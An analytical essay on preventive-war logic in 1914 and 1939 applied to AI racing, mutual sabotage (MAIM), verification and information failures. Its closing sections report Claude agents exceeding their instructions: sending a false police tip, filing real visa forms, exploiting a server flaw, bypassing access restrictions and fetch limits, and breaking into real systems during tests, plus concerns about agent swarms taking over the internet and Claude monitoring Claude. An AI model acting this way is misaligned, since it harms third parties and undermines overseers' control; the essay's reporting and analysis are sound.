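James Fearon explained the logic of preventive war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually some division of the disputed prize that both would prefer to fighting. They may fail to agree on one because they misjudge each other. Even when both know everything relevant, they may still fight if one cannot trust the other to keep the bargain.

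Suppose that two states dispute a prize worth 1. The declining state would win a war with probability 0.6 now but only 0.3 later, and war costs each side 0.1. Both know this. If the declining state fights now, it expects

0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5

If it waits, its rival will have a 0.7 chance of winning and will expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a war. The rival then has no reason to settle for less than 0.6, so the most it would concede is

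1 − 0.6 = 0.4

The declining state compares 0.5 with 0.4 and attacks.

Both states would do better than by fighting if the rising state could guarantee the declining state 0.55 of the prize permanently. The rising state would keep 0.45, whereas war now is worth only 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to it. But once it had grown stronger, it could demand at least 0.6, and no court could hold it to the old terms. The declining state may therefore attack even if it rightly believes that the rising state's leaders are sincere when they promise restraint.

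In general, if the declining state's chance of winning falls from *p* to *q*, and war costs it *c* and its rival *d*, it does better by fighting now when

*p* − *c* > *q* + *d*, or *p* − *q* > *c* + *d*

The shift in power has to be larger than the combined costs of war.

| Chance of winning, now and later | Cost of war to each side | Value of war now | Most the rival would concede later | Better choice |
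|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, then 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Fight |
| 0.6, then 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.55 | Wait |
| 0.6, then 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Wait |

This calculation ignores the present period, on the assumption that the later settlement matters far more. If the present matters enough, the rising state can prevent war by making concessions now. With the original numbers, handing over the whole prize for the present period would be enough if that period made up at least a sixth of the total value. The calculation also treats war as a single gamble that settles the matter for good.

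A pre-emptive motive comes instead from the advantage of striking first by surprise. Suppose two equally strong states each have a 0.5 chance of winning a prize worth 1, and striking first raises that chance to 0.65. If war brings each state losses of 0.1, each expects 0.55 from striking first. These expectations add up to 1.1, more than the whole prize, so no division can satisfy both. If surprise added only 0.05, each would expect 0.45 and a deal would be possible.

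### German fears of Russia by 1917

In 1914 Russia was starting a programme to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 per cent within four years and building railways in Poland that would bring its troops to the German frontier sooner. A week before the assassination in Sarajevo, Wilhelm II reportedly wondered "whether it might not be better to attack than to wait". Jagow recalled after the war that Moltke had urged him in May 1914 to provoke a war soon, because in two or three years Germany would no longer be able to win one. Bethmann Hollweg wondered whether to plant trees on his estate near Berlin, because he expected the Russians to be there in a few years. During the fighting he admitted that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense".

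Leaders in Vienna had the same fear. Alexander von Krobatin, the Austro-Hungarian war minister, argued in early July that it was better to fight at once because the balance of power could only get worse. Van Evera points out that the murders also created an unusually good political opportunity. Austria-Hungary was certain to fight beside Germany in a war that began in the Balkans, though it might not have done so over a colonial quarrel. There was also a chance that Britain might stay out.

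Germany's fear of decline is well documented, but the power-shift calculation does not quite explain its decision to go to war. Moltke expected a ruinous war. If each side's losses in such a war equal 0.3 of the value of what is in dispute, waiting is worse than fighting only when a state's chance of winning would fall by more than 0.6. A state that starts with a 0.6 chance cannot lose more than that, so on these numbers Germany should have waited.

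The result changes if a leader is sure that war will come anyway. He then compares a war now, worth 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, with a war later, worth 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. He suffers the same losses from fighting either way, so they cancel out, and even a tiny shift in power against him favours fighting at once. Moltke called a war unavoidable at the Kaiser's meeting in December 1912. That belief probably did more harm than any estimate of Russian strength, because it made the losses from war irrelevant to the choice of when to fight.

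It was also much harder to justify. In the debate that Robert Jervis and colleagues published, Schuker objected that Germany had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rearmed. Jervis thought that German fears "do not look unreasonable". Both can be right, because a government may sensibly worry about a stronger neighbour without treating an attack as certain. Germany could have raised taxes for defence, though it could not have matched Russia's population. Germany's own army increases after 1912 had also helped to provoke the French and Russian programmes that frightened it.

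### Hitler's shrinking lead

On 5 November 1937 Hitler met his foreign minister, his war minister and the heads of the three services. His adjutant, Colonel Friedrich Hossbach, wrote up the meeting a few days later. According to Hossbach's record, Hitler said that Germany must take the territory it needed by force by 1943–45 at the latest, because after that its weapons would be out of date and the rest of the world would have rearmed. He was willing to act as early as 1938 if France was busy with civil strife or another war.

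A. J. P. Taylor thought Hitler was only manoeuvring for more arms spending at the November 1937 meeting recorded in the Hossbach memorandum. The memorandum is certainly not a timetable, since the war began four years before 1943, the earlier of its two dates. But Hitler used the same reasoning again on 22 August 1939, when he told his commanders that Germany's favourable circumstances would be gone in two or three years.

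Adam Tooze, in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), gives an economic explanation for the hurry. After Munich, Hitler ordered an enormous military expansion that would make the air force five times as large, but Germany lacked the steel and foreign currency for it. In 1939 the army had to cut its ammunition orders. Britain and France were meanwhile rearming fast and could hope to buy from American factories. Germany's lead was therefore shrinking sooner than Hitler had expected in 1937, and the pact with Stalin improved its position at an opportune time.

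Hitler's fear of losing his lead in armaments explains the timing of the attack better than the motive. Britain and France were rearming because Hitler had frightened them, and neither wanted German territory. A German government content with its borders could have safely let the lead disappear. An agreement to freeze armaments might have calmed Bethmann Hollweg in 1914, but it would only have given Hitler longer to use his lead.

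### The cult of the offensive

How much a government fears a stronger neighbour depends on what it thinks strength can achieve. If defenders have the advantage, an enemy with 40 per cent more soldiers may still be unable to conquer anything, and a three-day head start is worth little. Van Evera argued that before 1914 Europeans believed attackers had the advantage. This "cult of the offensive" made every shift in the balance of power look larger, which strengthened the motives for both pre-emptive and preventive war.

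The evidence from recent wars should have discouraged the belief that attacking was safer than waiting. Machine guns, barbed wire and repeating rifles had all helped defenders, but the French general Ferdinand Foch used arithmetic to argue that better firearms favoured the attack. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everybody fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everybody fires ten times a minute, the difference grows to 10,000. Foch's arithmetic was correct, but he left out the fact that defenders could shelter in trenches while the attackers crossed open ground.

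In *The Ideology of the Offensive* (1984), Jack Snyder argued that general staffs favoured attack partly because it served their organisational interests, such as autonomy, prestige, growth and wealth. Attacking lets an army fight the campaign its staff has planned instead of having to improvise in defence. The promise of a decisive victory also justifies a large budget and gives civilians less reason to interfere.

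In France, republican politicians distrusted the officer corps after the Dreyfus affair, in which the army had convicted a Jewish captain of treason on false evidence. They wanted shorter military service and more reliance on reservists. Officers replied that only long-serving troops could carry out an attack, so an offensive strategy protected the kind of army they wanted. German planners needed a quick victory to escape a war on two fronts and persuaded themselves that they could win one. In Russia, one group of officers wanted to attack Germany and another wanted to attack Austria-Hungary. Russia compromised by attacking both, with too few men for either attack.

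Lieber disputed most of this, arguing that German leaders neither misjudged modern weapons nor attacked out of fear that their enemies would move first. One of Van Evera's own footnotes supports the second claim. It records that Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, was at one stage content for Germany to mobilise two or three days after Russia.

Snyder, who replied to Lieber in their exchange, had already argued in his book that German planners believed in a quick victory because they needed one. That argument is consistent with much of this evidence. If he is right, we would expect the planners to have privately feared a long war, and their fear does not show that they chose the plan on its merits. It is stronger evidence against Van Evera's claim that German leaders thought conquest was easy. On balance, the cult of the offensive explains the haste in Paris and St Petersburg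 better than the decision in Berlin, where fear of the later 1910s mattered more than fear of the following week.

### Racing and slowing down among AI developers

A competitor may overtake a frontier developer that stops to test a model. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Jervis taught the game on the first day of his introductory course and recalled that a student would occasionally ask who had put the players in this situation. The AI companies largely put themselves in this situation, and a government could change the rules.

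A race between two companies may not be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a company values racing alone at 4, slowing together at 3, racing together at 2 and slowing alone at 1. It will then race whatever it expects its rival to do. But if it fears an accident so much that racing alone is worth only 2.5, it will slow down as long as it is confident that its rival is slowing too. In that case the companies need a way to check on each other, but not the penalties that a prisoner's dilemma would also require.

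There is some evidence for the more hopeful version. On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier developers published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which Willison (2026) reported as having 1,324 signatures. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for mechanisms to be ready, not for an immediate slowdown. They would apparently like to slow down together if they could, though signing the letter doesn't commit them to anything.

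In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further that September and called for slower progress, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought the risk would be greatly reduced if developers had an extra year or two before models became critically dangerous and spent it on alignment.

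His plan had three steps.

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that included a speed limit on AI research by AI. The law would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one (Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Anthropic promised to wait 14 days on its own. It also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called that delay "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more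 than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

The difference between the two waiting periods is a rough measure of the fear of falling behind. Amodei would accept a wait four to six times as long if it also bound his competitors. He called the 14 days a small first step and an experiment, so the gap may also reflect caution about an untried rule. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was scathing. He had already compared the September plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. After reading the new essay, he changed the 50 to 85.

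David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, attacked the plan in September. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he said the companies were free to slow down whenever they liked. He said they should stop asking for an antitrust exemption so they could "form a cartel", and stop asking for an approval process to replace product liability.

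Anthropic's six-week delay shows that Sacks is partly right, because a company can slow down alone. But six weeks is well within the gap between competitors, and nobody has shown that a company would give up its whole lead. *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that in June Sacks put the American lead over China at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose it. His position is awkward, because a voluntary slowdown long enough to matter would use up that lead too.

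Liability does not remove the incentive to race either. It makes a company pay for harm it has caused, but no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than its assets are worth. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability and says that complying with a safety law should not protect a developer from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) endorsed this view in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

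The worry about a cartel is more serious. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition was dangerous but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A speed limit can keep the leader ahead whatever the leader intends, which is a reason for someone else to set the limit but doesn't justify going without one.

The 1914 fear of waiting applies only partly to companies. A developer that falls behind loses customers, staff and investors, but its rival cannot invade it, and it can catch up with its next model. The danger is that it responds by skipping precautions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes work by Stafford and colleagues, who found that technology races were especially dangerous when competitors were closely matched, and that spending on safety can increase the risk because it encourages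 developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

### Threats of mutual sabotage

The parallel with preventive war is much closer between states. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of preventive attack as a deterrent. They expect that any great power would sabotage a rival's project before it produced a system that could dominate the world, by hacking it or, if that failed, by bombing the computers. Since each side can do this to the other, neither should try for sole control. They named the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War.

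The power-shift calculation shows why "preventive" sabotage might appeal to a government that is falling behind. Its rival cannot credibly promise not to use a superintelligent system once it has one, so the government threatens to sabotage the system before it is built. If the rival believes the threat, it holds back and the government does not have to carry it out.

Sabotage harms each side much less than war does. If it could settle the contest with a loss of only 0.02 to each side, a shift in power of more than 0.04 would be enough to justify it, compared with 0.2 in the earlier example. Smaller losses make the threat more believable, but the calculation suggests that they also give governments a dangerous reason to act on small or doubtful shifts. The victim may then retaliate, and the losses would no longer be small.

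Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation objected in 2025 that the nuclear comparison is misleading. A government can recognise a nuclear attack when it happens and then retaliate, but under MAIM it would have to attack a research programme based on a guess about where the research was heading. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was more sympathetic but thought that governments following the proposal would act too late, because once AI systems are improving themselves, a rival might not have time to notice and respond.

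AI is also hard to observe. Hatz lists this among the standard objections to nuclear analogies, along with private companies' role in developing AI. Fear of sabotage would make AI even harder to observe, because a government that expects an attack will hide its computers, leaving its rival to act on worse information. Russia and France hid their early military measures in 1914 for much the same reason.

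MAIM would probably give governments some reason for caution, since they would want to avoid even a small risk of losing a very expensive data centre. But it is a poor substitute for an agreement because it relies on the same fear that made the Central Powers gamble on war.

### What would make it safe to wait

An agreement to go slowly has to protect each side against the other's cheating. Each side has to be able to see what the other is doing, even if it doesn't trust the other's intentions. Suppose a country secretly breaks a limit, inspectors take three weeks to find out, and its rival takes three more to resume work at full speed. The country that cheated gains a six-week lead. If a lead that long can't decide anything important, the rival can safely wait. Otherwise, inspectors have to work faster, or the limit has to apply earlier, when a lead matters less.

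The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed could do part of this work within the United States. The United States and China have much less to build on. Amodei welcomed a new hotline for reporting incidents, but the other side would learn only what the caller chose to report. The Toda Peace Institute has argued that coordination among democracies is not enough and that governments should borrow from decades of arms control, in which rivals checked on each other despite very little trust.

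The terms of an agreement matter as well as the inspections. In 1946 the American government presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. According to one study in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other.

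Amodei's proposals have a similar weakness. He told American readers that the country would keep its lead under coordinated pacing, and he wants to keep restricting the export of advanced chips to China. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI. These assurances make a slowdown easier to defend in Washington, but they also imply that the agreement would leave China permanently behind, which is what a declining power fears. To remove that fear, the United States would have to offer something lasting, such as a share in the benefits or limits on what either side may do with its most powerful systems, and China would have to be able to verify that the United States was delivering it.

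How urgent this is depends on what a lead in AI is worth.

| | Lead in mobilisation, 1914 | Lead in AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two to four days at most, according to Van Evera | A few months between American developers, according to Amodei; six to nine months over China, according to Sacks |
| How rivals notice it | Posters, troop trains and reservists leaving work, mostly within a day | Product releases, leaks and spying; a developer can use a model internally before announcing it |
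| How it ends | The other side finishes mobilising | Rivals copy the ideas, steal the model or train their own |
| Possible gain | Territory and the first battles | Customers and revenue; perhaps military superiority |

An army that mobilised first lost its lead unless it used it at once. AI leads may also be short-lived. Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, studied how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project. He concluded that even security as tight as the project's would let the key ideas in AI leak, leaving rival teams close behind. If so, racing gives only a brief advantage, and a government a few months behind has little reason to panic.

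Recursive self-improvement could instead widen the leader's advantage. If each model makes its developer faster at building the next, a lead of three months could grow to six and then to a year. The country behind would face a shift like the one Germany feared from Russia, but over months instead of years. Amodei says progress has sped up since the summer of 2026, but everyone can speed up without the leader pulling away. Evaluators inside several companies could compare how much each company's models shorten the work on their successors, to find out whether the gap is growing before a frightened government has to guess.

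## Information that did not reach the people deciding

An evaluator who finds that one AI company is getting further ahead of the others must still report it to someone who can act on it. In 1914 and 1939, some important facts reached the people in charge late, in distorted form, or not at all.

Accurate information can fail to reach decision-makers in several ways, and each needs its own remedy. One department may keep a secret from another. Intelligence may be wrong before anybody passes it on. Advisers may tell a leader what he wants to hear. Members of a close group may suppress their doubts because they value agreement too highly, which the psychologist Irving Janis called groupthink in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972).

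| Failure | Example | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy between departments | Moltke's staff hid the Liège attack from the chancellor | Civilians who read the war plans in peacetime |
| Faulty intelligence | British estimates of what German bombers could do | Assessors from outside the air force |
| Advice shaped to please a leader | Ribbentrop's assurances about Britain | A leader who rewarded unwelcome reports |
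| Groupthink | No clear case; writers often suggest Chamberlain's circle | Somebody with the job of arguing the other side |

### What the German chancellor knew about Belgium

Bethmann Hollweg apparently did not learn until 31 July 1914 of the plan to seize Liège, but he had known since at least 1913 that the army meant to march through Belgium. Jagow had asked Moltke that year whether the army could do without the invasion, and Moltke had said no. On the night of 29 July 1914, Bethmann asked the British ambassador for a promise of British neutrality. He offered not to take any French territory in Europe, but he would not promise to stay out of Belgium.

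The staff had kept the schedule from Chancellor Bethmann. He did not know that he would have only a few days after mobilisation to bargain, because the attack on Liège had to come first. A chancellor who thinks he will have a week or two can leave his hardest bargaining until after mobilisation.

The chancellor wrote in his memoirs that civilians never took part in the military debate at any war council during his time in office. He also thought that a layman had no business judging military necessities. So the secrecy suited both sides, and he did not press the soldiers for details they did not volunteer.

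Knowing earlier would have helped most in peacetime, when he could have asked for a different plan. By late July 1914 it might have made him press Vienna a few days sooner, but he would still have been willing to risk a continental war.

### The secret staff talks and the British cabinet

In January 1906, during a quarrel between France and Germany over Morocco, Grey allowed British and French officers to discuss how a British army might fight in France. The prime minister and the war minister knew about the talks, but most of the cabinet did not hear of them for more than five years.

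On 23 August 1911, a few ministers met the service chiefs in the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the government on strategy. General Henry Wilson explained how British divisions would join the left of the French line. The prime minister, H. H. Asquith, had not invited the ministers most likely to object. They were angry when they found out that autumn, and in November the cabinet resolved that staff talks must not commit Britain to fight and that future talks needed cabinet approval. Wilson continued talking to the French on those terms.

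Dominic Cummings, chief adviser to the British prime minister Boris Johnson in 2019 and 2020, calls this meeting "rather shambolic" and the only serious discussion between soldiers and politicians of how military strategy related to the Belgian guarantee (Cummings, 2025). He blames Asquith for never making his colleagues say whether they would accept a German occupation of Belgium.

Disagreement within the cabinet explains Britain's hesitation in 1914 better than the secrecy of its military talks with France does. By then every minister had known about the talks for more than two and a half years, and they still disagreed about whether to fight. On 29 July the colonial secretary, Lewis Harcourt, was sure that at least nine colleagues would resign with him if the cabinet chose war.

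Ministers were also busy with Ireland, where civil war seemed possible. Churchill (1923) recalled in *The World Crisis* that the cabinet spent a long Friday afternoon on 24 July discussing it. Grey then read out the Austrian ultimatum. The cabinet had hardly discussed the Balkan crisis in the four weeks since Sarajevo, although nobody had hidden it from them.

### How the Kaiser came to read Serbia's reply too late

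Serbia answered Austria-Hungary's ultimatum on the evening of 25 July 1914. Wilhelm II was on his yacht off Norway and returned to Potsdam on the 27th. The German Foreign Office had the text of the reply by that afternoon, but Wilhelm did not read it until the morning of the 28th, more than sixty hours after Serbia delivered it. He then wrote to Jagow, the foreign secretary, that Austria should occupy Belgrade as a guarantee and negotiate. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia the same morning.

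Part of the delay was ordinary slowness, since Vienna was in no hurry to send its ally a conciliatory document. But on the afternoon of the 27th, the German ambassador in Vienna had told Berlin that Austria-Hungary would declare war within a day or two, partly to forestall mediation. Anyone who wanted the Kaiser's opinion before the declaration therefore had a reason to hurry.

Bethmann did not forward the proposal until late on the evening of the 28th. He left out Wilhelm's view that no reason for war remained, and told the ambassador not to give the impression that Germany wanted to hold Austria back. Fischer treated this as deliberate obstruction, and the altered instructions, at least, are hard to explain otherwise.

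The delay probably mattered more than the chancellor's ignorance of Liège. On 28 July Wilhelm, who alone could overrule both the chancellor and the general staff, wanted to stop, but his officials weakened his message. The Austrian government might have hesitated if it had received the message a day earlier and in his own words. Yet Wilhelm could have telephoned or telegraphed Franz Joseph himself, and he left the matter to the officials.

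### The Stanford study of the 1914 documents

A leader can also have the right information and be too frightened or tired to use it. In the 1960s Robert North, Ole Holsti and colleagues at Stanford University tried to measure this with content analysis, in which trained readers sort the statements in a text into categories and count them.

The researchers used documents that monarchs, heads of government and foreign ministers in the five main powers wrote between late June and 4 August 1914. For each of roughly 5,000 statements, coders recorded who held the view, which country he was describing, what that country was doing or feeling, and towards whom. Judges then rated the intensity of each statement on a nine-point scale, so that the researchers could follow how much hostility each government perceived from day to day.

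Holsti's *The 1914 Case* (1965) measured leaders' stress by how much hostility they perceived. As perceived hostility rose in late July, leaders wrote more about how little time they had and less about the distant future. They described themselves as having few or no options, but thought their enemies could still choose. On 31 July, for example, Tsar Nicholas wrote that he could not halt his mobilisation, while Germany demanded that he do so.

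Holsti, North and Richard Brody compared these perceptions with what the governments did. Leaders in Germany and Austria-Hungary saw more violence in the Entente's actions than the coders did, while the Entente's leaders saw less in the actions of Germany and Austria-Hungary. In an earlier paper, Dina Zinnes, North and Howard Koch found that Germany and Austria-Hungary went to war although their leaders thought themselves weaker. They concluded that a strong enough sense of injury can outweigh doubts about one's own strength.

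Critics such as Robert Jervis doubted that such counts could reveal what leaders thought. A statesman who writes "we have no choice" may believe it, or he may be preparing an excuse. Bethmann's remark that the stone had started rolling would count as evidence of narrowed options, but Schuker suspected that Bethmann aimed it at the Social Democrats. The count also depends on which papers survived, and several governments had published theirs to show their innocence.

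The measure of stress has a weakness too. Russia really was mobilising on 30 July, so a German who described it as more threatening than the week before may have been calm. The number of options really had shrunk as well. To show that stress distorted judgement, the researchers would have needed a measure of stress that did not come from the same sentences.

The study is therefore better evidence of how leaders described the crisis than of what stress did to them. One of its findings is still useful. If each government believes that only the other can still stop, each has reason to explain its own constraints early, before the explanation sounds like an excuse.

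### British estimates of German air power

The best-documented intelligence failure before the Second World War is Britain's assessment of the German air force. Wesley Wark traced it through the British archives in *The Ultimate Enemy* (1985) and found that estimates were sometimes too low and sometimes too high.

Until about 1936 the Air Ministry expected Germany to expand slowly, because it assumed that the Germans would put training and efficiency first, as the Royal Air Force did. Hitler undermined that belief in March 1935 by telling British ministers that his air force was already as large as theirs. The claim was false but alarming. For the next two years or so, the estimates were too high rather than too low.

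The worst mistake was overestimating the damage German bombers could do. In October 1936 British planners estimated that a German air offensive would cause 20,000 casualties in London on the first day and 150,000 within a week. German bombs and missiles killed or seriously injured about 147,000 civilians in Britain in the entire war.

The German air force had mainly prepared to support the army, but British airmen assumed it had prepared a sudden bombing attack on a capital, which they believed could win a war. In September 1938 General Hellmuth Felmy, who was responsible for planning air operations against Britain, reported that he could not achieve a decisive result with the aircraft he had, but British ministers went to Munich believing that he could.

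Wark also noticed that the military assessments became more confident in early 1939, although the balance of forces had improved far less than their tone. The Chiefs of Staff had described the worst case before Munich, but began to look for ways to win a war afterwards, when one was more likely. This makes it harder to treat their advice as an independent cause of policy, because policy was also influencing the advice.

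Better estimates would have removed one strong argument for Munich. Chamberlain had other reasons, including the reluctance of France and the Dominions to fight and his belief that Hitler's demands had a limit, so a correct estimate might have persuaded some of his colleagues before it persuaded him.

No office was responsible for putting the evidence together. The army, navy and air force each had an intelligence branch, and the Foreign Office kept its own political reports, so one ministry counted aircraft while another guessed at Hitler's intentions. The Joint Intelligence Committee, set up in 1936, served the Chiefs of Staff and had little influence. For most of its first three years it worked without regular help from the Foreign Office, and a Foreign Office chairman took over only in the summer of 1939. When reports of imminent attacks arrived in the winter and spring of 1938–39, they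 often reached ministers before anyone had compared them.

Combining departments does not guarantee a better answer, however. The forecast of 150,000 casualties came from a joint committee of all three services.

### Advice within Hitler's government

Ribbentrop was ambassador in London from 1936 to 1938, so Hitler had some reason to listen to him about Britain. In January 1938 he wrote to Hitler that Germany should regard Britain as its most dangerous opponent, but by the summer of 1939 he was assuring Hitler that the British would not fight for Poland. He was sure enough, or wanted to seem so, that in August he bet the Italian foreign minister, Galeazzo Ciano, a collection of old weapons against an Italian painting.

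Diplomats with different views had trouble reaching the decision-makers. Herbert von Dirksen, the ambassador in London, returned to Germany in August and later complained that Ribbentrop would not receive him. Ernst von Weizsäcker, the senior official in the Foreign Ministry, also warned that Britain would fight.

Some such warnings did reach Hitler. General Georg Thomas, who ran the armed forces' economics staff, recalled sending him figures in the last days of August to show that Germany could not sustain a world war. Hitler replied that he did not share the worry now that he had the Soviet Union on his side. The leadership could also learn what the British were saying from Göring's agency, which tapped telephones and read telegrams.

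Hitler had also seen pessimists proved wrong. General Ludwig Beck, Halder's predecessor as chief of the army's general staff, had warned in 1938 that an attack on Czechoslovakia would bring in Britain and France, and resigned when he could not persuade the other generals to resist. The Munich Agreement then gave Hitler the Sudetenland without a war. Beck's warning had therefore apparently failed by the time any adviser repeated it in 1939, while Ribbentrop's forecast matched what Hitler already believed. Replacing Ribbentrop would probably have achieved little unless Hitler had also wanted a different kind of adviser.

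This was flattery and competition for favour rather than groupthink. Hitler's cabinet had stopped meeting, so there was hardly a group whose members could press one another to agree.

Chamberlain's government is a more plausible case. Reaction's *In a crisis the British system only works with a great leader* describes establishment groupthink before the Second World War. Chamberlain relied on a small circle of ministers and on Sir Horace Wilson, an official with little experience of diplomacy. But his closest colleagues disagreed with him at important moments. On 25 September 1938 Halifax told the cabinet that he could no longer support pressing the Czechs to accept Hitler's latest terms, and Duff Cooper, the minister in charge of the navy, resigned over Munich. Since ministers heard these objections, the majority may have made a mistake that groupthink doesn't explain.

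### Cummings on pre-1914 crisis management

Cummings thinks British governments still handle crises badly for some of the same reasons. In a talk at the Orwell Prize Festival that UnHerd covered, he complained that Britain has "pre-1914 crisis management systems" alongside technology that could burn half the world in an afternoon.

Taken literally, the claim is wrong. Engelsberg Ideas' *Britain's elite needs a history lesson* points out that the Cabinet Office and much of the rest of the British government's machinery date from the First World War. The crisis committee that meets in the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, known as COBR, is newer. Ministers set up its predecessor in the summer of 1972, after a miners' strike brought the country within days of losing most of its electricity and the government was slow to find out what was happening (Haddon, 2010). Cummings knows this history, and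 his own essay dates the Cabinet Office to December 1916.

Cummings's complaint makes more sense as one about method. In *Systems problems but no systems thinking or systems management* (2021), he called COBR "totally inadequate". His 2025 essay describes officials who settle matters in advance and then give ministers scripts to read at the official meeting.

In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Cummings said that the Treasury routinely hid financial data from the prime minister's office. He said he made the two offices share their spreadsheets, and that the Treasury stopped sharing within about three hours of his leaving. He also thinks that officials use classification to conceal failures in defence and nuclear safety. Cummings dislikes most of the people he is describing, so his account needs checking. If he is right about the Treasury, its behaviour resembled that of a general staff that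 hides its timetable from the chancellor.

Sam Freedman, who worked with Dominic Cummings at the Department for Education, had already criticised his general outlook in *What Dominic Cummings Gets Wrong* (2022). Freedman agreed with much of Cummings's diagnosis but objected that Cummings wants to find a few geniuses and free them from restrictions. In Freedman's view, regulation, institutional norms, processes and open information matter more than brilliant people, because they also restrain bad people.

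The German case supports Freedman's view. Moltke's staff consisted of a few carefully selected, able officers with great freedom from civilian interference, and they used that freedom to write a plan that the chancellor did not understand. Cummings is right, though, that a committee can follow every procedure without asking the main question, as the British committee did in August 1911. Freedman and Cummings largely agree that people at the top should see the underlying data.

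In an earlier essay about AI and nuclear weapons, *On the referendum #31*, Cummings warned that many nuclear incidents go unreported and that AI will make crises faster and more confusing. AI companies have since begun reporting their own incidents.

### A false murder tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page had a form that the Philadelphia police use to collect tips about unsolved murders. The model filled it in and indicated that it might have information about a killing. According to AFP, as quoted in Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited it from logging in, creating accounts or entering personal data.

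Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website's system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. The police did not know about it until Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives the date as 7 October, which was 81 days after the event and two days before the company published its findings.

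Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, cites a report that Anthropic itself took more than two months to discover what had happened. If so, it found out after 18 September and told the police within about 19 days. Most of the delay would then have come from not knowing rather than from withholding the news, and a stricter duty to report would have shortened it by less than three weeks.

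Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) grouped such episodes into four kinds. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on what it could fetch. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request, and said it had briefed the White House and notified every government agency involved.

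*Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that Claude agents sent the State Department 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, after the practice websites meant for them failed to load. Since it happened again in August, either nobody had noticed the May applications or the correction had not worked. President Trump's AI task force responded to Anthropic's disclosures by demanding that companies report unauthorised behaviour immediately, which it called "not optional".

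The demand deals with secrecy between a company and the government but does little about faulty detection, which was the larger problem in Philadelphia. Anthropic had already run into that problem. In July the company disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributed this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet.

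Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three such incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts. Staff came across the missed transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and found a fourth incident from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no other case as serious.

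The fourth incident is good evidence for outside scrutiny. The company's own search had missed it, and the company found it only while preparing to show the transcripts to METR, before METR had read them. The wider search relied on Claude to review the conduct of Claude models, so it could have missed anything the reviewing model failed to recognise as a problem.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

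Anthropic went further in October, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have roughly the same access as employees. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, and that it wanted evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it did.

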